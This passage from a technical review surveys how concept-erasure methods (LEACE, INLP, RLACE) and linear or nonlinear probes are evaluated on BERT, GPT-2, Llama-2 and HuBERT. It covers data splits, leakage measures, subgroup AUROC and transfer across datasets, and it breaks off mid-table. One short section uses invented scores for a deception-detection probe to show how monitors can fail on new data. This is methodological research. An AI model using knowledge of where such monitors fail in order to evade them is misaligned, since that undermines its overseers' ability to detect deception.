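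The effect was larger in restaurant reviews, where the concept was the reviewer's opinion of the service. Among the Qwen probes equivalent to the best, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

Klein also trained probes on data in which the two properties were independent. For the most accurate of these probes, the average effect of swapping gender fell to between −8% and 8% of the gap. The correlation in the training data therefore seems to cause most of the problem.

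A test on product reviews supports this. First-person words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words correlated with negative sentiment, the probes came to depend on them at least as much as on negation, which does correlate with negative sentiment in ordinary reviews. A truth probe could fail in the same way if the prompts in its training data always prescribed the true answer.

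Balancing the training data didn't remove the effect entirely. In the restaurant reviews, changing the food still moved the service scores of the most accurate Qwen probes by 2% to 28% of the gap. Opinions of food and of service lie along similar directions in the activations (cosine similarity 0.65 to 0.83). A probe for one may therefore respond to the other even when the labels are independent.

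These measurements depend on the edits changing only what they should. Klein used two language models to check the edits, but their agreement was only poor to moderate. The gender swaps are the most convincing, since both models accepted 93% of them.

The size of the problem can also depend on training choices such as batch size. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes probes trained to distinguish male professors from female nurses, a task that can be solved using either gender or profession. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe trained with large batches was less than 55% accurate when used to predict gender, so it had relied mostly on profession. Probes trained with smaller batches relied on the two more evenly. Researchers using the same data could therefore find different directions and label them as the same concept.

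### Several directions for one concept

An eraser can miss a concept because of correlation with another property, but also because several directions can each partly predict the concept, so removing one leaves the others. Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to repeat its projection for this reason.

An informal experiment on GPT-2 shows how much the choice of direction matters. A researcher collected sentences about men and women and trained a linear classifier on the activations between the 23rd and 24th of the model's 48 layers, which predicted gender with 95% accuracy. After the researcher removed the classifier's direction from the activations, a new classifier still reached 90%, and the text that GPT-2 wrote hardly changed. When the researcher instead removed a single direction found with RLACE, accuracy fell to about 50%, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

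The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6. Projecting out the first therefore leaves 80% of the length of the second, which helps explain why the concept survived.

The classifier finds a direction that separates the genders cleanly but matters little to GPT-2's output. RLACE finds a direction with a large difference between the genders, which matters more to the output. The researcher at first thought the classifier had found the largest difference and RLACE the cleanest separation, because the titles on two plots were swapped. That reading suggested, strangely, that GPT-2 ignored its largest features.

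He credits the explanation to Haghighatkhah and colleagues. Their point about support vector machines and border examples also applies to the four groups of nurses and surgeons. When the groups are equal, the averages for women and men are 3 apart. Projecting out the max-margin direction (0.89, 0.45) leaves them 1.34 apart, so a new probe can still detect gender, whereas projecting out the difference between the averages leaves nothing for a linear probe to detect. The explanation fits GPT-2 only loosely, because the experiment used a different kind of linear classifier and the genders overlapped slightly.

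The evidence about GPT-2's behaviour is also limited, since it comes from a few generated sentences. The researcher got similar results for left-wing and right-wing politics. But in another small model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing the RLACE direction damaged the generated text on every topic. A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents gender specifically.

For a concept with two values, removing one direction is always enough to guard the fitting data, as the previous section showed, so INLP's many steps don't show that a model stores many separate copies of gender. Ravfogel pointed out in the same discussion that INLP needs many directions even on its training set, so sampling error can't explain why it needs so many.

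Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested what the extra INLP steps do to word vectors. After 35 steps, the correlation between vector similarity and human judgements of word similarity had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the gain came between steps 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely predict gender any more. For comparison, they removed gender with one class-mean projection and then removed 34 random directions. The average correlation was 0.478, nearly the same as with INLP. The later INLP steps seem to have much the same effect as removing directions at random.

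Redundant cues become a problem when the new text contains only some of those in the fitting data. Suppose one number in the activation records the pronouns in a biography and another records the first name, each +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The class averages differ by (2, 2), so the eraser removes the direction (1, 1). In first-person biographies, which have names but few gendered pronouns, the difference would be about (0, 2). Removing (1, 1) would reduce the gap between the class averages only from 2 to 1.41, even though both cues indicate gender.

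Removing both directions would solve this, but INLP wouldn't find the second one from these fitting data. Once it had removed (1, 1), only the difference between the two cues would remain. That difference is noise as long as the pronouns and the name always agree, so the next classifier would have nothing to learn from. Finding the second direction requires fitting data in which some biographies contain only one of the two cues.

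## How to test whether a subspace holds on new data

After fitting an eraser for gender, a researcher still has to choose which biographies to test it on, which probe to train, and what to compare the probe's score with. A bad choice on any of these can make a poor eraser look good. The choice of data comes first, because no probe can make up for a bad split between training and test data.

### Three separate sets

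Naowarat and colleagues split the labelled examples into three non-overlapping sets. They estimate the concept subspace from the fitting set, train a new probe on the probe set, and score that probe on the test set.

The test set has to be separate because a probe can memorise its training labels. LEACE also has to be fitted on different data from the probe, because a probe trained on LEACE's fitting set scores at the baseline everywhere. In the speech model HuBERT, speaker leakage was 54.4% when LEACE was fitted on other speakers, but 2.7%, the majority baseline, when it was fitted on the probe's training examples.

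Fitting the eraser on all the examples before splitting them can make a probe learn a direction that is backwards in the test data. Suppose someone fits LEACE on 2,000 biographies, then splits them into a probe half and a test half, each with 500 women and 500 men. LEACE makes the class averages equal across all 2,000. If the women's average lies slightly to one side of the men's in the probe half, it must therefore lie equally far to the other side in the test half.

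These chance differences add up over 768 dimensions. In whitened coordinates, the difference between the averages in one half has a variance of 1/(1,000 × 0.25) = 0.004 per dimension. Forcing the differences in the two halves to cancel reduces this variance to 0.002, which gives a squared length of about 1.53 over the remaining 767 dimensions. A probe that scores along this difference would have an AUROC of about Φ(−1.24/√2), or 0.19, even if the activations never contained any information about gender.

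A small probe training set also makes erasure look better than it is. By the earlier estimate for BERT-sized activations, if an eraser is fitted on 10,000 examples, a probe trained on another 10,000 reaches an AUROC of 0.61, but one trained on 1,000 reaches only about 0.55. A leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many examples the probe was trained on.

Finally, the test has to use a new probe. After Naowarat and colleagues removed the directions of a logistic-regression classifier from BERT's activations, a new classifier still predicted gender with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 99.1% before.

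### Dividing by person or source

A random split can put two photographs of the same person, or two sentences from the same article, in different sets. If one is used to train the probe and the other to test it, the probe can predict the label from the identity of the person or article, which makes leakage look too high. If one is used to fit the eraser and the other is in the test set, the eraser has already been fitted to a very similar example, which makes leakage look too low.

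In their experiments on image models, He and colleagues kept all the photographs of one person, or all the X-rays of one patient, together. They divided the people into five groups and used each group once as the test set. They used data from 80% of the remaining people for the eraser and from the other 20% for the probes used to attack it. They set aside a tenth of the people in each part for choosing settings. For text, one might keep together everything from one author or website, or all the prompts made from one template.

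Error bars should be calculated over the same unit, because treating photographs of one person as independent makes the intervals too narrow. He et al. calculated their intervals by resampling whole people or patients with replacement 1,000 times.

A concept such as speaker identity needs a slightly different split. A probe can identify only the speakers in its labelled training data, so its training and test sets must share speakers. To test whether a speaker subspace covers new speakers, Naowarat and colleagues fitted the subspace on 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probe on 40 others. They used 70% of each speaker's audio frames (short slices of a recording) to train the probe and the rest to test it.

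### Four measures

A fitted subspace splits each activation into a part inside it and a part outside it. Naowarat and colleagues train probes on each part for the concept itself and for another concept, which gives four measures. The table gives their best and worst cases for a gender subspace in BERT, with occupation as the other concept.

| Measure | What it is | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
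| Retention | Accuracy for gender, inside | 99.1% (accuracy on the whole activation) | 53.5% (majority baseline) |
| Leakage | Accuracy for gender, outside | 53.5% | 99.1% |
| Purity | Error rate for occupation, inside | 70.0% (always guessing "professor") | 25.3% (error on the whole activation) |
| Interference | Error rate for occupation, outside | 25.3% | 70.0% |

Studies of probing usually report something like retention, and studies of erasure report leakage and interference. Retention alone can mislead. The logistic-regression directions in the example above had a retention of 99.3% and a leakage of 98.7%, so gender could be predicted from those directions and also from the rest of the activation. Any conclusion about the shape of "the" gender subspace would have depended on which of these subspaces the researcher found.

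High retention may also be weak evidence for the method that found the subspace. Naowarat and colleagues compare each subspace with random ones of about the same size, averaged over five draws. After they fine-tuned BERT to predict occupation, random subspaces with at most 28 of the 768 dimensions gave 84.1% accuracy, the same as the whole activation, and the best fitted subspace gave 84.7%. Information about occupation was evidently so widespread in the activations that almost any subspace of that size would have been enough to predict it.

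Purity and interference depend on the number of classes. A single gender direction can hardly distinguish 28 occupations, so its purity is almost bound to be high. This makes it worth testing in both directions. With LEACE, erasing gender raised occupation error only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while erasing occupation raised gender error from 0.9% to 15.1%.

The best cases are only approximate limits. For occupation in the original BERT, retention reached 77.7% in one subspace, compared with 74.7% for the whole activation, because a probe with fewer inputs overfits less. All four measures also depend on how well the whole activation predicts the concept. A model that barely represents gender has low leakage without any erasure, so two models can differ in leakage even if the eraser works equally well on both.

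All four use accuracy or error, which can hide leakage when a concept is rare. Suppose 5% of texts have the concept, and a probe's scores for texts with and without it are normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart. The best possible threshold gives 95.01% accuracy, barely more than the 95% from always answering "absent", but the AUROC is 0.76. For rare concepts, evaluations should report AUROC alongside accuracy.

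### How strong the probe must be

A linear probe is the right test of a linear guarantee, but a weak test of whether gender has gone from the activations. On the erased activations of celebrity photographs, the linear probes of He and colleagues had average AUROCs of at most 0.55, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model.

A neural network probe can also fail because it didn't learn to use information that is still present after erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found this while developing their nonlinear eraser, described in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. After they applied a simplified version of the eraser, their network probes scored at chance, but a nonlinear support vector machine recovered the concept with about 80% accuracy. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks,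 the networks did about as well as the support vector machine.

Akbari and colleagues test each erased dataset with ten probes and report the highest accuracy. Three of the probes are neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained from different random starting points. The other seven are support vector machines, which classify a text by its similarity to labelled examples. They differ in how quickly similarity falls with distance and how heavily training errors count.

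Taking the highest of ten scores slightly overestimates leakage, because the highest score is partly due to luck. That seems the right direction to err in when the claim is that a concept has been erased. He and colleagues instead used separate validation data to choose between a linear probe and a network. This avoids the bias but can select the weaker probe when there is little validation data. Their validation sets for the X-rays contained only one to nine images with a chest tube and no collapsed lung. For one of the three image models, the selected probes averaged 0.648 among patients with the same diagnosis, whereas always using the network would have given 0.731.

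Akbari and colleagues compared their ten standard probes with a deeper network, which had five hidden layers, and with random forests, which combine many decision trees. Neither recovered more gender information from BERT's activations than the ten probes did. The deeper network's accuracy on its own training data also fell close to chance as erasure progressed, which they take as evidence that the activations for the two genders overlapped.

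This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the battery. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible enough network could memorise any finite sample. A network that can't fit its training labels may also just be hard to train, as in the case they describe.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) also train new classifiers after erasure, and add further probes and a permutation test, which compares the statistical dependence between activations and labels with the dependence after shuffling the labels. On the BERT biographies, their classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which they describe as approximately chance. Men make up 53.7% of the subjects, so always guessing "male" would score about two points lower. If the test set had the original 99,000 or so biographies, the standard error would be only about 0.16 points,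 so this small gap would probably not be due to sampling noise.

### Leakage within subgroups

Even the strongest probe can miss a concept if you run it only on the whole population. Suppose erasure leaves a single number in each activation, and the data contain equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons.

| Group | Women | Men | AUROC for "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
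| Nurses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surgeons | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone | Half 1, half 0 | Half 1, half 0 | 0.5 |

The number is independent of gender across the whole population, so no probe of any kind can predict gender from it better than chance. But the number and the person's occupation together determine gender exactly.

He and colleagues measure this with the conditional AUROC. They give the probe the subgroup as an extra input, calculate the AUROC separately within each subgroup, and take a weighted average:

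conditional AUROC = v₀ AUROC₀ + v₁ AUROC₁.

A subgroup's weight is its share of all within-subgroup pairs of one example with the concept and one without. In the table, a network with access to the occupation can reverse the score for surgeons and reach an average of 1. A linear probe can't, because it applies the same direction to both occupations. It gets 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, or the other way round, averaging 0.5. The subgroup values therefore need to be reported along with the average.

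The X-rays are a real example, again from image models. The concept is the chest tube, and the subgroup is the diagnosis (collapsed lung or not). Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.88 − 0.11)/2, or about 0.89. After LEACE, probes using only the activations reached 0.80. An auditor who compared these two figures would conclude that the activations contained no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides.

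The conditional AUROC was 0.77. The population-wide figure did not reflect this because only about a fifth of its pairs compare two images with the same diagnosis.

Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Let q be the share of nurses, c₁ and c₀ the covariance between activation and gender among nurses and among surgeons, ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of women, and m₁ and m₀ the average activations. If erasure has made the overall covariance with gender zero, then

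(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

When women are more common among nurses and the average activation still differs between the occupations, the right-hand side isn't zero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. An eraser therefore can't hide gender from linear probes both overall and within each occupation without also removing the difference between the occupations' averages. Before choosing a test, the researcher has to decide whether she needs gender hidden overall or within each occupation.

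### What chance alone would produce

A probe can score above 0.5 by chance, especially when a subgroup is small. Each X-ray test set had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung, yet more than half of the pairs used to compute the conditional AUROC included one of these images.

To estimate how high the probes could score by luck, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels in the training data among images with the same diagnosis, retrained the probes, and scored them. Over 20 repetitions, the 97.5th percentile of the scores was 0.578. The observed score of 0.77 is far above this threshold, but a score of 0.56 could have been luck. The threshold for the celebrity photographs, which had many more examples, was 0.523. The X-ray threshold is rather imprecise because, with 20 repetitions, the 97.5th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores.

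Shuffling within subgroups preserves the correlation between tube and diagnosis. Shuffling across all the images would destroy that correlation as well, so the comparison would no longer isolate what the activations add to the diagnosis.

### Holding out a whole dataset

To test whether a subspace holds under distribution shift, a researcher with several datasets can fit it on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. Testing an eraser requires training a new probe on one part of the held-out dataset after erasure and scoring it on another part, to see what information remains. A probe intended as a monitor must be tested unchanged, with the same alarm threshold, because its users won't have labels for the new data.

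It also helps to train a second probe on part of the held-out dataset. This table uses invented AUROCs for a deception probe.

| Held-out dataset | Probe from the other datasets | Probe from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Sales emails | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Role-play | 0.15 | 0.93 |

The activations for the sales emails carry information about deception, but the transferred probe doesn't detect it. If both probes had scored near 0.5, the activations might not have represented deception in those emails.

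The transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.15 on the role-play data, which means it ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing the sign of its scores reverses every pair and raises the AUROC to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so an AUROC well below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it. Such a low score can occur when the probe has learned a correlated property and the correlation is reversed in the new data. The probe would do worse than chance as a monitor, but anyone with a few labelled examples could notice the reversal and correct it. An eraser that left such a score would therefore not have hidden the concept.

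The decision to reverse a score has to be based on examples outside the test set, because choosing the better sign each time gives an average above 0.5 even on pure noise. An AUROC below 0.5 can also come from overlapping sets, as with the 2,000 biographies, so it is worth checking the split first. The three transferred scores in the table average 0.52, which would suggest that the probe never works, but it works well on one dataset and ranks examples in reverse on another.

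A held-out dataset also loses its value if the researcher keeps using it to choose between methods. He et al. explored their ideas on 20% of the people in the celebrity photographs and left the other 80% untouched until they had fixed their hypotheses. They had no untouched X-ray data, and they report that earlier exploratory runs had already used the X-rays.

### Which test supports which claim

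The claims in this table assume a good result: scores near the baseline for an eraser, and high scores for a probe.

| Test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| New linear probe, trained and scored on LEACE's fitting data | The code does what the algebra says |
| New linear probe, with separate fitting, probe and test sets | Linear probes with that much training data can't recover the concept from new samples of the same source |
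| The same test, divided by person or source | The result extends to people or sources absent from the fitting data |
| The same test, with new classes | The subspace covers the concept beyond the classes used to fit it |
| Several kinds of nonlinear probe, highest score reported | None of the kinds tried can recover the concept |
| Retention compared with random subspaces | The fitted subspace carries more of the concept than others of its size |
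| Interference | Erasure does little harm to the other concept tested |
| AUROC within each subgroup, with a probe that knows the subgroup | The probes tried learn little about the concept beyond what the subgroup reveals |
| Eraser from other datasets, new probe on the held-out one | Erasure carries over to that dataset, for the probes tried |
| Unchanged probe on a held-out dataset | The probe ranks examples correctly there; its alarm threshold needs a separate check |

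## Experiments that fit, probe and test on separate samples

New samples from the same source as the fitting data are the easiest new data for an eraser to handle. Even on these, researchers who used separate examples for fitting, probing and testing have usually recovered part of the concept. For gender in BERT, a new linear probe scores anywhere from five points above the majority baseline to nearly as high as it would without erasure, depending mostly on which direction the eraser removes.

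### Gender in "debiased" word vectors

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method that finds the main direction along which ten pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" differ, and removes it from words that aren't explicitly gendered. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues trained new word vectors that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can drop. Both groups judged their methods by how far words still lay along the direction from "she" to "he".

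In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the vectors still encoded gender elsewhere. They excluded explicitly gendered words and took the 2,500 most male and 2,500 most female of the rest, ranked by their original position along that direction. The most female included "petite" and "sassy", and the most male included "rookie" and "burly". They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the words and tested it on the other 4,000. After the first method, it predicted gender with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before. After the second, its accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary vectors.

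They also ran a clustering algorithm, which groups points without using labels, on the 1,000 most gendered words. The two groups matched the genders with 92.5% accuracy after the first method and 85.6% after the second. Words with similar stereotypes evidently stay close together after one direction is removed.

The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its success doesn't contradict any guarantee about linear classifiers. Accuracy would probably also be lower on less strongly gendered words. But a linear classifier also did well after Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions from a similar set of vectors, each direction being the difference between a hand-picked pair of gendered words. It still reached 80.7% accuracy on strongly gendered words, compared with 54.4% after they instead removed ten INLP directions and 49.3% after they removed 35.

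INLP had learned its directions from thousands of words like those in the test, whereas the hand-picked directions came from words like "mother" and "father". So the choice of fitting words made a large difference even with the same number of directions. But these results probably overstate how well INLP works. The paper describes only one training set, so the new classifiers seem to have learned from the same words as INLP, which keeps removing directions until linear classifiers fail on those words.

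The result also depended on the probe. After INLP, the type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance accuracy, but small neural networks could still recover gender. Another of their tests, which needs no trained classifier, counts how many of a profession's 100 nearest words originally leaned towards one gender and correlates that count with the profession's own original leaning. INLP lowered the correlation only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect subject matter, since "chemist" will be close to other scientific words whether or not the vectors contain gender information.

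### Changing only the probe's training data

The most direct evidence that reusing data hides leakage comes from *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, an informal project from a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers. The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta, and the utility dataset from the ETHICS collection. This dataset consists of pairs of short scenarios, labelled by which is more pleasant. For example, forgetting a virus-proof mask when visiting a pet store is better than forgetting it when visiting a nursing home.

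The researchers split about 13,700 training examples in half. They used one half to fit an eraser that removes a direction for pleasantness from the activations. After applying the eraser, they trained a new linear classifier on the other half and scored it on about 4,800 test examples. Its accuracy was above 50% with either LEACE or class-mean projection as the eraser. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they instead trained the classifier on the half used to fit the eraser. The eraser and test set were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the classifier's training data.

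Sampling error alone could explain a result like this. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the eraser was fitted on about 6,850 pairs. With these numbers, the residual formula of He and colleagues gives an AUROC of 0.78 if the probe has the same number of examples. This is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the concept was easy to detect before erasure, when the best probe for pleasantness reached only about 83% accuracy.

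Removing the direction found by that best probe, a logistic regression, made no visible difference to what a new classifier could learn. Neither did removing the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate", which had classified about 78% of the test pairs correctly. A direction can therefore detect a concept well even if removing it does almost nothing to erase that concept.

The post also treats the new classifier's accuracy on its own training data as an upper limit on the information left. This limit is not very informative here because, with fewer than two examples per dimension, an unregularised linear classifier can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

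### Gender and occupation in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues provide the most thorough comparison on text. On the biographies and BERT activations from *LEACE*, they compared five ways of choosing a subspace:

- Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis pick the directions that best separate the classes.
- The class-average method removes all the directions that the averages themselves span.
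- The covariance method removes the directions in which the activations covary with the labels. For two classes, this is the same as class-mean projection.
- LEACE adds whitening to the covariance method.

The table gives the leakage to a new linear probe. The fine-tuned models are versions of BERT trained further to predict occupation, and their columns show averages over five training runs.

| Subspace removed | Gender, original BERT | Gender, fine-tuned | Occupation, original BERT | Occupation, fine-tuned |
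|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 96.1% | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Random | 99.1% | 96.1% | 74.3% | 84.2% |
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 92.7% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
| Discriminant analysis | 99.0% | 94.1% | 63.0% | 84.2% |
| Class averages | 58.2% | 66.6% | 29.8% | 37.9% |
| Covariance | 58.6% | 67.8% | 30.0% | 37.9% |
| LEACE | 58.6% | 68.5% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| Majority baseline | 53.5% | 53.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

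For gender in the original BERT, removing the logistic-regression direction is hardly better than removing a random one. The three methods based on averages remove most of what a linear probe can use, but a gap of about five points remains. *LEACE* reported chance accuracy on the same biographies, with a probe trained on the same data that the eraser was fitted to.

With two classes, the three methods based on averages all remove the direction δ that joins the class averages, so their results are not independent confirmations. The class-average method also seems to remove a second direction, because it takes out both averages and not just their difference. This would explain why it raises the occupation error from 25.3% to 30.5%, while LEACE raises it only to 26.5%.

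One can also see why LEACE does well on both leakage and retention, the accuracy for the concept inside the subspace. For two classes, the formula for LEACE simplifies to

x′ = x − s(x)δ, where s(x) = δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The score s(x) is the one that linear discriminant analysis uses, up to a constant. LEACE therefore measures gender along one direction and subtracts it along another. In the fine-tuned models its retention for gender is 95.9%, exactly that of discriminant analysis, whereas the covariance method retains only 72.9%. Its leakage is close to that of the covariance method. The same pattern holds for occupation, and for the speech experiments below.

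For the original BERT, occupation leakage falls all the way to the baseline, which appears better than the result for gender, but accuracy is a less sensitive measure of leakage for occupation. A probe with only weak evidence will still be most accurate if it predicts the most common occupation, "professor", almost every time. The gender classes are almost equal in size, so weak evidence changes many more predictions.

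All of these probes are linear, so 58.6% is a lower limit on how well someone could recover gender from the erased activations. BERT is the only text model in the comparison, and gender would probably be easier to recover after erasure in models with more dimensions.

### Is the gender leakage just sampling error?

A rough check suggests that the five-point gap isn't noise in the test set. The version of the dataset that Ravfogel and colleagues used has 255,710 training, 39,369 development and 98,344 test biographies. If Naowarat and colleagues had about as many for the eraser, the probe and the test, respectively, the standard error of a test accuracy would again be about 0.16 points, far smaller than the gap.

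The eraser's own estimation error should also be small. With 768 dimensions and 53.5% of the subjects in the larger class, the residual formula gives a squared difference between the class averages of

767 / (255,710 × 0.535 × 0.465) ≈ 0.012.

The two classes' averages are therefore still about 0.11 standard deviations apart. If both classes are normally distributed, the best possible linear probe would classify 53.8% of the test biographies correctly. A probe that learns the direction from 39,369 examples would do worse.

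A result of 58.6% would require the averages to be about 0.41 standard deviations apart. The squared difference would then be 14 times what the formula predicts, which is what it would predict for an eraser fitted on only about 18,000 biographies.

This check is rough, and its assumption of normal distributions may be wrong. If a few extreme biographies account for much of the variance and most of the others lie close together, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations could separate the genders better than the calculation implies. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy, so it would help to report the probe's cross-entropy on the test set. If that cross-entropy were no lower than a constant guess's, the extra accuracy would be consistent with the theorem.

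Occupation alone could account for the 58.6% accuracy. *TaCo* (2023), a paper on a different eraser, calculates that someone who knew only a person's occupation could guess their gender with 62% accuracy, and the activations still predict occupation well after LEACE. But occupation may not be the source, because a probe could also score below 62% while picking up gender differences among people with the same job, as happened with the chest tubes in the X-rays.

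### Leakage after fine-tuning

Sampling error is an even less likely explanation for the fine-tuned models. The numbers of biographies and dimensions are the same as before, so the formula gives the same squared difference of 0.012. Gender was also slightly harder to predict before erasure, at 96.1% instead of 99.1%, yet leakage after LEACE rises to 68.5%. Sampling error could explain that much leakage only if the eraser had learned from just 3,400 or so biographies.

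Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how the activations represent the concepts and may make these representations more redundant. This could explain why removing the logistic-regression direction for occupation has no effect in the fine-tuned models. It explains the LEACE results less well, because removing the difference between the two class averages prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender, however many redundant cues there are, as long as the averages are the same in new texts.

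Perhaps they don't because the model treats texts from its own training set differently. Researchers normally fine-tune a model on the training part of a dataset, which is also where the erasers learned their directions. The model has then been trained on those biographies and their occupations, so its activations for them may cluster more tightly by occupation than its activations for new biographies. Since gender correlates with occupation, the difference between the average activations for each gender could change too. The eraser and the probe would then get data from different distributions, even with a random split.

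One could test this conjecture by fine-tuning a model on half of the training biographies and comparing erasers fitted on each half. If the eraser fitted on the half not used for fine-tuning left less leakage, that would be a good reason to set aside separate data for the eraser when fine-tuning a model.

### Familiar sounds from new voices

Naowarat and colleagues ran their remaining experiments on the speech model HuBERT, mostly on the eleventh of its twelve layers. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and each short slice of a recording has an activation of 768 numbers. The two concepts were the phone, which is the speech sound in each slice and has 39 classes, and the identity of the speaker.

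The subspaces were fitted on five hours of speech from 40 people, and the probes and the test used nearly six hours from 40 others. The phone classes are therefore the same in both samples, and only the speakers are new.

| Subspace removed | Phone leakage | Speaker leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 79.9% |
| Random | 87.6% | 77.4% |
| Logistic regression | 85.6% | 63.0% |
| Discriminant analysis | 86.0% | 63.6% |
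| Class averages | 29.6% | 54.3% |
| Covariance | 29.6% | 54.4% |
| LEACE | 29.6% | 54.4% |
| Majority baseline | 7.8% | 2.7% |

As with gender in BERT, the methods based on averages remove most of the phone information that a linear probe can use, but 29.6% is still nearly four times the baseline. HuBERT produces about 50 activations per second, so the erasers were fitted on roughly 900,000. But these come from only 40 voices, and neighbouring slices of a recording are very similar, so they amount to far fewer independent examples. If people pronounce the same sound differently, the averages for 40 new voices will differ somewhat from those for the original 40.

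### New speakers

For speaker identity, the eraser was fitted on different speakers from those in the probe and test sets. After LEACE, the probe kept about two thirds of the accuracy it reached without erasure. LEACE still lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions, so different groups of speakers must differ partly along the same directions. The subspace also worked poorly for identifying the new speakers, with a retention of 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the whole activation.

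Leakage fell to the baseline when LEACE was fitted on the probe's own training examples. Naowarat and colleagues take this as a sign that the first subspace had overfitted to its 40 speakers. That is plausible, but the new eraser was fitted on the same slices of audio as the probe, as well as the same speakers, and using the same slices guarantees zero linear leakage whatever the concept. Fitting the eraser on other recordings of the speakers in the probe set would separate the two effects. The phone results suggest that some leakage might remain even then.

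Naowarat and colleagues provide better evidence by fitting LEACE on many more people. They used LibriSpeech recordings of 1,172 speakers, none of whom were in the test. This many speakers can differ in all 768 dimensions, so the researchers chose how many dimensions the subspace should have. The table also gives the error rate for phones inside the subspace (purity, higher is better) and after erasing the subspace (interference, lower is better). The error rate for phones on the whole activation is 12.2%.

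| Dimensions removed | Speaker leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 200 | 15.4% | 73.5% | 13.2% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |
| 768 | 2.7% | 12.2% | 92.1% |

Increasing the number of speakers from 40 to 1,172 while keeping the number of dimensions at 40 reduced leakage from 54.4% to 39.7%. Some of that improvement may come from having much more audio per dimension, not just more speakers. But most of the overall reduction in leakage came from removing more dimensions. The averages of 40 speakers differ in at most 39 dimensions, so an eraser fitted on them can't cover all the ways in which another 40 might differ.

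At 500 dimensions, leakage falls to 6.9%, but the subspace is no longer specific to speakers. Its purity of 30.2% means that a linear probe can identify phones from inside it with about 70% accuracy. Erasing it still does little harm to phone identification, because the other 268 dimensions are enough to identify phones with 82.9% accuracy. This might be acceptable to someone who only wanted to hide the speaker and keep the words, but a subspace that takes up two thirds of the activation's dimensions would reveal little about how HuBERT represents speakers.

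Some of the fall in leakage may come from the number of dimensions removed, since erasing any 500 of 768 leaves a probe with less information. Speaker information also seems more fragile than phone information. In random subspaces about as large as the ones fitted on the 40 speakers, a probe reached only 7.5% accuracy for speakers but 57.9% for phones. Erasing 500 random dimensions would show how much of the reduction is due to the fitted directions.

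Complete erasure can't serve as a fallback, because it would require every speaker to have the same average activation. If the averages of 1,172 speakers differ in all 768 dimensions, the only linear eraser that makes them equal gives every slice of audio the same activation. The last row of the table shows this case, with speaker identification at the baseline and a phone error rate of 92.1%.

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the 40-speaker experiment at every layer of HuBERT and found that using a different layer didn't avoid the problem, because retention and leakage rose and fell together. The early layers had higher retention but also left more speaker information outside the subspace.

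Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with any concept that has an open-ended set of classes, such as faces or the world's languages. Authorship would be an example in text. One could run a smaller version of the experiment on the biographies by fitting an eraser on 20 of the 28 occupations and training a probe to distinguish the other eight. Naowarat and colleagues fitted their occupation subspaces on all 28, so their evidence about unseen classes comes only from speech.

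## Experiments that carry an eraser to new text or to the model's own output

Few researchers seem to have fitted an eraser on one dataset and tested it on another in the same language. The closest experiments use multilingual models, keeping the concept and the model the same but changing the language. Researchers have also evaluated erasers by the model's own predictions after erasure, without training a probe.

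### Gender in English, French and Spanish

Multilingual BERT is a version of BERT that Google trained on Wikipedia text in many languages. For *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) collected its activations for the English biographies and for similar ones in French and Spanish. They first trained a linear gender probe in each language and tested it unchanged on the other two. Each transferred probe's accuracy was at most three points below that of the probe trained in the test language.

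They then fitted INLP with 100 steps in each language and applied each fit to all three languages. The table gives the accuracy of a new linear classifier for gender.

| Biographies | No eraser | English eraser | French eraser | Spanish eraser | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
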